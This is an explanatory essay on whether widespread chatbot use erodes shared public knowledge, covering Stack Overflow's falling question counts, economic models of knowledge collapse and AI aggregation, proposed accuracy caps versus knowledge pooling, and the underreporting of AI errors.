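The AI Act makes companies responsible for overseeing AI, but much of what a society knows about a technology comes from users who have no duty to report what they learn. Suppose a programmer finds that a new version of a software package sorts dates wrongly, spends three hours tracing the cause and posts the fix on a public forum. If the post later saves 100 people an hour each, the programmer's three hours of work will have saved others 100 hours.

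A chatbot that can repair the programmer's own code in ten minutes changes the decision, because the programmer weighs ten minutes against three hours and ignores the 100 hours that would go to strangers. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit to people other than the one who decides. We therefore can't work out AI's effect on a society by adding up its effects on individuals, since each person may gain from using the chatbot while the group ends up knowing less.

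The other 100 people don't need the post if the chatbot can also repair their code. They lose out if the chatbot fails on their version of the problem, or if it could only have learned the fix from posts like this one.

### Fewer questions in public

The best data on such contributions come from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions in public. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these counts from the site's database.

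| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |

In the first seven months of 2026, people asked only 12,322.

The number of new questions on Stack Overflow was already falling before ChatGPT. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, also points to a 2023 moderators' strike and changes in the site's rules on AI content. But the count fell by about 15% a year between 2020 and 2022, and at that pace the site would still have had about 800,000 new questions in 2025. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites stronger evidence from del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT.

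Many of the missing questions may be little loss, since questions beginners have already asked many times, such as how to reverse a list, add little to the archive. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to sort questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%, while the share of basic ones fell from about a third to 6.7%.

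Han and colleagues conclude that more complex knowledge persists, but they measure shares of questions, and the total number of questions is collapsing. If the same shares applied to the whole site, advanced questions fell from about 17,000 a month in 2022 to about 1,800 in December 2025.

The mix of people answering questions also changed after ChatGPT's release. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) compared the year before the release with the year after. Users who had mostly answered questions posted fewer answers, while those who had mostly asked them began to answer more. The second group's answers were worded more like ChatGPT's, and the people who posted the questions accepted a smaller share of them.

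This doesn't show that programmers know less, since they may be working out the same problems in private chats and company documents. But other people can't search private chats or correct the mistakes in them.

### How shared knowledge could vanish

A shrinking archive could be a one-off loss, or it could lead to further losses. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a 2026 paper by MIT researchers Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, presents a mathematical model in which either can happen.

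A doctor treating an infection needs general knowledge, such as which drugs still kill which bacteria, and context-specific knowledge about the patient. The two are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. Acemoglu and colleagues go further and assume that context-specific knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge. For example, knowing which bacterium a patient has doesn't help if nobody knows what kills it.

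A doctor who puts effort into a hard case learns about the patient and, as a by-product, a little about bacteria in general. Knowing about the patient helps the doctor make a better decision, while the general knowledge adds to what later doctors share, which the doctor isn't rewarded for.

The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. The stock of general knowledge changes from one period to the next as follows:

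1/X′ = 1/(X + λE) + Σ²

X is the precision of general knowledge now, and X′ is its precision in the next period. E is the whole community's effort, and λ is the precision each unit of effort adds. Σ² is how far the world drifts between periods, for instance as bacteria become resistant. Without effort, drift slowly makes old knowledge useless.

The precision of a person's knowledge about their own case is:

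Y = 1/σ² + μe + τ

Here σ² is the variance between cases, so 1/σ² measures what the person knows before looking at the case. e is the person's own effort, μ is how much each unit of effort adds, and τ is the precision of the AI's advice. In the basic model, the AI advises only on the individual case.

Each person then chooses e to make this payoff as large as possible:

D·P(X) + (1 − D)·P(X)·P(Y) − e^α/α

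P is the chance that an estimate with a given precision is close enough to the truth, which is 68% for a precision of 1 and 95% for a precision of 4. D is the share of the possible gain that general knowledge brings alone. The last term is the cost of effort, and α (greater than 1) sets how steeply that cost rises. The AI's τ and the person's e both raise Y, so better advice makes effort less worthwhile. That assumption fits the experiments in which people with a chatbot practised less.

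Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stock of shared knowledge starts with a precision (the inverse of variance) of 1 and that doctors' effort adds 1. The total precision of 2 means a variance of 0.5. Drift then adds a variance of Σ² = 0.5, which returns the precision to 1 for the next period. At this level, doctors are right about the general question 68% of the time. If an AI permanently halves their effort, the stock settles at about 0.78 and they are right 62% of the time, so shared knowledge declines but does not collapse.

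But effort would then fall below half, because learning about a patient is also worth less when there is less general knowledge. Whether this ends in disaster depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward, which economists call the elasticity of effort. In the model, this elasticity equals 1/(α − 1).

The tipping value of the elasticity is 4. When the stock is already small, shrinking it to a quarter cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a sixteenth and halves the reward for effort. With an elasticity of 4, effort also falls to a sixteenth (½ to the fourth power), which is just enough to maintain the stock. With an elasticity of 5, effort falls to a thirty-second, and the stock keeps shrinking towards zero. With an elasticity of 3, effort falls only to an eighth, and the stock recovers.

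If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI reduces the stock of general knowledge but doesn't eliminate it at any finite level of accuracy. If it is above 4, a community may end up with a lot of general knowledge or none, depending on how much it starts with. More accurate AI raises the starting amount needed to avoid ending up with none. Beyond a certain accuracy, the community eventually loses all its general knowledge, however much it starts with.

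An elasticity above 4 is a strong assumption. It means that people cut their effort by more than a third when the reward for it drops by 10%.

### Why more accurate AI can make people worse off

Better advice about individual cases has diminishing returns, because someone who is already right 95% of the time has little left to gain. Losing general knowledge does more harm when less of it remains. In this invented example, D is zero, so people need both kinds of knowledge.

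| AI advice | Right about the general question | Right about the case | Right about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| Fairly accurate | 85% | 90% | 77% |
| Very accurate | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The table leaves out the effort people save. Acemoglu and colleagues include it and still find, under a mild technical condition, that long-run welfare peaks at some level of AI accuracy and then falls. As accuracy grows without limit, welfare falls to zero even when the elasticity is below 4.

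That last result depends heavily on the assumption that advice about a case is worthless without human general knowledge. A parent who knows no pharmacology can still give a child the right dose if a chatbot's advice takes the pharmacology into account. The basic model leaves out this possibility because its AI never supplies general knowledge.

### A cap on accuracy, or better pooling

Acemoglu and colleagues show that a regulator could prevent the collapse by adding random noise to the AI's advice. If general knowledge has already run low, the regulator first suppresses all advice until people have rebuilt that knowledge, then permits advice with a permanent cap on its accuracy. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls both phases necessary, but in the paper, a community with plenty of general knowledge can skip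 the first, and no cap is needed if the AI's accuracy is below the ideal level.

The moratorium appears to do little harm because the calculation counts only average welfare over an unlimited future, which gives no weight to patients who get worse advice for ten years. The cap would also be hard to set because nobody has measured the quantities needed to calculate the best precision. In the model, for very large communities with an elasticity above 4, the best precision is at least 80% of the level that causes collapse, so a regulator who overshot it by a quarter could cause the collapse the cap was meant to prevent.

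Kallel and El Louadi add that no company wants to make its product worse, and that governments would struggle to verify whether other countries were complying with a limit. They think rules for particular professions are more feasible.

The other proposal is to pool what people learn more widely, for example through public forums and open databases. In the model, this always helps because each person's effort informs more people, and the larger stock of shared knowledge makes learning more worthwhile for everyone, which leads them to add still more to it. The benefit diminishes as communities grow. In large communities, each tenfold increase in size raises the level of AI accuracy that people can safely tolerate by only the same fixed amount.

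Pooling knowledge probably doesn't always help outside the model. In the model, nobody seeks general knowledge for its own sake, so nobody stops looking for it because others have found it. But real programmers stopped digging when they found an answer on Stack Overflow. Still, pooling doesn't obviously harm anyone, which makes it a much better bet than a cap.

### Teachers, curiosity and machines that discover things

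Everyone in the model is identical, lives for one period and learns only to make a better decision. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real societies have older specialists whose main work is to preserve knowledge and pass it on. In human populations, roughly a third of adult women are past childbearing age and still productive, and anthropologists think their help shaped how long humans live. Older specialists keep teaching even when a chatbot gives novices good advice. Once the model includes them, the stock of shared knowledge can no longer fall to zero.

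Robbins is right about zero, but a community can lose much of its shared knowledge before reaching it. In the earlier illustration, if specialists supply 10% of the original effort and everyone else stops, the stock settles at 0.4 instead of 1, and doctors are right about the general question 47% of the time instead of 68%. Specialists also start as juniors, so if AI reduces the number of juniors, there will eventually be fewer specialists.

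Kallel and El Louadi argue that doctors and engineers keep learning because of licences, liability, reputation and curiosity, so the effort they put into learning may change little as AI improves. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that compulsory training makes effort less responsive to AI. The danger is therefore greatest where people learn only because they need an answer and nobody checks whether they understood it, as in much everyday chatbot use.

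A stronger objection is that AI now produces general knowledge itself. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the computer-checked proofs of 2026 are another clear example. AI can also help a busy programmer write up a private fix as a public explanation, which would raise λ.

In one version of Acemoglu and colleagues' model, machines add a fixed amount to general knowledge each period. The stock of knowledge then never reaches zero, but more accurate advice still lowers it. That result assumes the machines' discoveries stay constant while their advice improves, but in practice the same progress tends to improve both. In another version, better AI also pools human knowledge more effectively, and the stock still vanishes in the limit unless pooling improves fast enough. The outcome therefore depends on whether AI's contributions to shared knowledge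 grow faster than the losses from relying on its advice, which we can't determine from theory alone.

Nobody has estimated the elasticity of effort, how fast general knowledge goes out of date, or how much people's effort adds to it. Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams that get AI at different times and counting their public contributions. They admit this would measure how contributions respond to AI, which is not quite the elasticity in the model. For now, the paper is good evidence that a collapse is possible in principle, but it gives no evidence of how likely one is.

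### One AI for everyone or several local ones

Pooling works so well in that model because every contribution is a fresh observation. An AI that trains on people's beliefs after it has influenced them gets something less useful. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, examine this case. Each person starts with one unbiased but imprecise estimate of some quantity, and then beliefs change step by step:

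new belief = (1 − β) × average of acquaintances' beliefs + β × AI's answer

new AI answer = ρ × old AI answer + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of everyone's beliefs

β is how much a person relies on the AI. A high ρ means that the AI updates slowly. The weights in the second line represent how much of the training data comes from each group.

Suppose 75 people in one group have estimates that average 10, and 25 people in another have estimates that average 6. The best combined estimate is 9. If the groups rarely talk to each other, then in the model the larger one has about 90% of the influence, because it has more members and each member has more contacts. Everyone ends up believing about 9.6. An AI that draws over 90% of its training data from the larger group makes this error worse if both groups rely on it equally. An AI that gives the smaller group more weight may help, but it can also overcorrect.

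The researchers found that if the AI updates slowly enough, some range of training weights beats having no AI across many degrees of segregation and any pattern of reliance. If it updates too fast, essentially no weights meet that standard, because the AI keeps learning from beliefs that its own answers have just shaped.

This is a very demanding test, and an AI that fails it could still help in most real societies. The proof also requires the range of societies to include extremely segregated ones. If the majority is three times the size of the minority, the range must include societies where people are over 60 times as likely to have a link within their group as across groups. According to the paper, the result may hold under weaker conditions.

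They then compare one global AI with several local ones. If farmers know about soil and fishers know about tides, a local system for each topic learns from the group that knows it, and learning improves on both topics compared with having no system. Replacing the two with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic, because a single set of weights can't favour farmers on soil and fishers on tides.

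But the local systems do better partly because the model assumes that each one learns from people who know its subject. A real chatbot might learn to give more weight to farmers on soil and to fishers on tides, but the model rules this out. The result is therefore a better argument against treating all sources alike than against large AI systems themselves.

### When copying is cheaper than finding out

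*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) presents an earlier model of how unusual knowledge can be lost. People choose between traditional research, which can turn up anything, and a cheaper AI, which mostly returns typical answers. The public's picture of the world comes from the 100 most recent findings. As more people choose the AI, rare findings drop out of that picture. With the model's default settings, a 20% discount on AI leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount.

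That figure is a distance between two statistical distributions in a simulation, so it doesn't mean people hold 2.3 times as many false beliefs. People in the model can seek out unusual sources if they expect to benefit, which limits the damage.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) adapts an older puzzle from the study of cultural evolution. Suppose a right answer is worth 1. People can find it themselves, which subtracts, for example, 0.3 from their payoff, or ask an AI, which subtracts nothing. If the AI is right more than 70% of the time, asking gives the higher average payoff, so more people ask. They then write down what the AI told them, and the next AI trains on those copies, some of which are out of date because the facts have changed. Accuracy falls until it reaches 70%, when everyone is only as well off as before the AI existed.

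The result is weaker when some people find learning harder than others. In one of Le's examples, this difficulty ranges from 0 to 0.6. The AI's accuracy then settles at 81% and the average payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.84. People who find learning hardest gain the most.

Checking helps even more. If people can check each answer, with each check subtracting 0.05 from the payoff, and look for the right answer when they find a wrong one, the payoff rises to about 0.93 and stays there. But Le assumes that checking a wrong answer always reveals the error, and Shaw and Nave's participants accepted most wrong answers to puzzles they could have checked in seconds. Le has not tested this part of the model on real users.

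### What people know about AI's own faults

None of these researchers modelled knowledge of AI's mistakes, so applying their results to it is an inference, but the situations are very similar. For example, a nurse who notices that a chatbot misreads labels giving the strength per 10 millilitres corrects the dose and moves on, because a public warning would take another ten minutes and mostly help strangers.

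Shared knowledge about AI also goes out of date quickly, because a warning about one AI model may not apply to its replacement. In the first mathematical model, this corresponds to a large Σ², which means people have to keep contributing just to maintain the current level of shared knowledge.

As AI becomes more accurate, its faults become rarer but also harder to learn about. Suppose 100,000 people each ask an AI ten questions of a kind it gets wrong once in 1,000 times. They receive 1,000 wrong answers. If they notice 20% of these and report 1% of those they notice, the public gets two reports. If the AI made a tenth as many errors, the public would get an average of one report for every five groups of this size. Peterson's model suggests that warnings about unusual faults, such as those that affect only a rare disease or a language with few speakers, would disappear first.

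There are also reasons to be less worried. Testers can look for faults on purpose, which is much easier than waiting for patients with resistant infections. Charlotin, with his database of invented court cases, and Lee, with his British list, collect errors for others to use, much like Robbins's specialists.

Pooling error reports looks far more useful than capping AI accuracy, which would add to the mistakes people have to catch. If reporting were easy enough that people reported 10% of the errors they notice, the same 100,000 users would produce 20 reports instead of two. AI companies could collect these reports inside their chatbots, but other users and outside testers would learn from them only if the companies published them.
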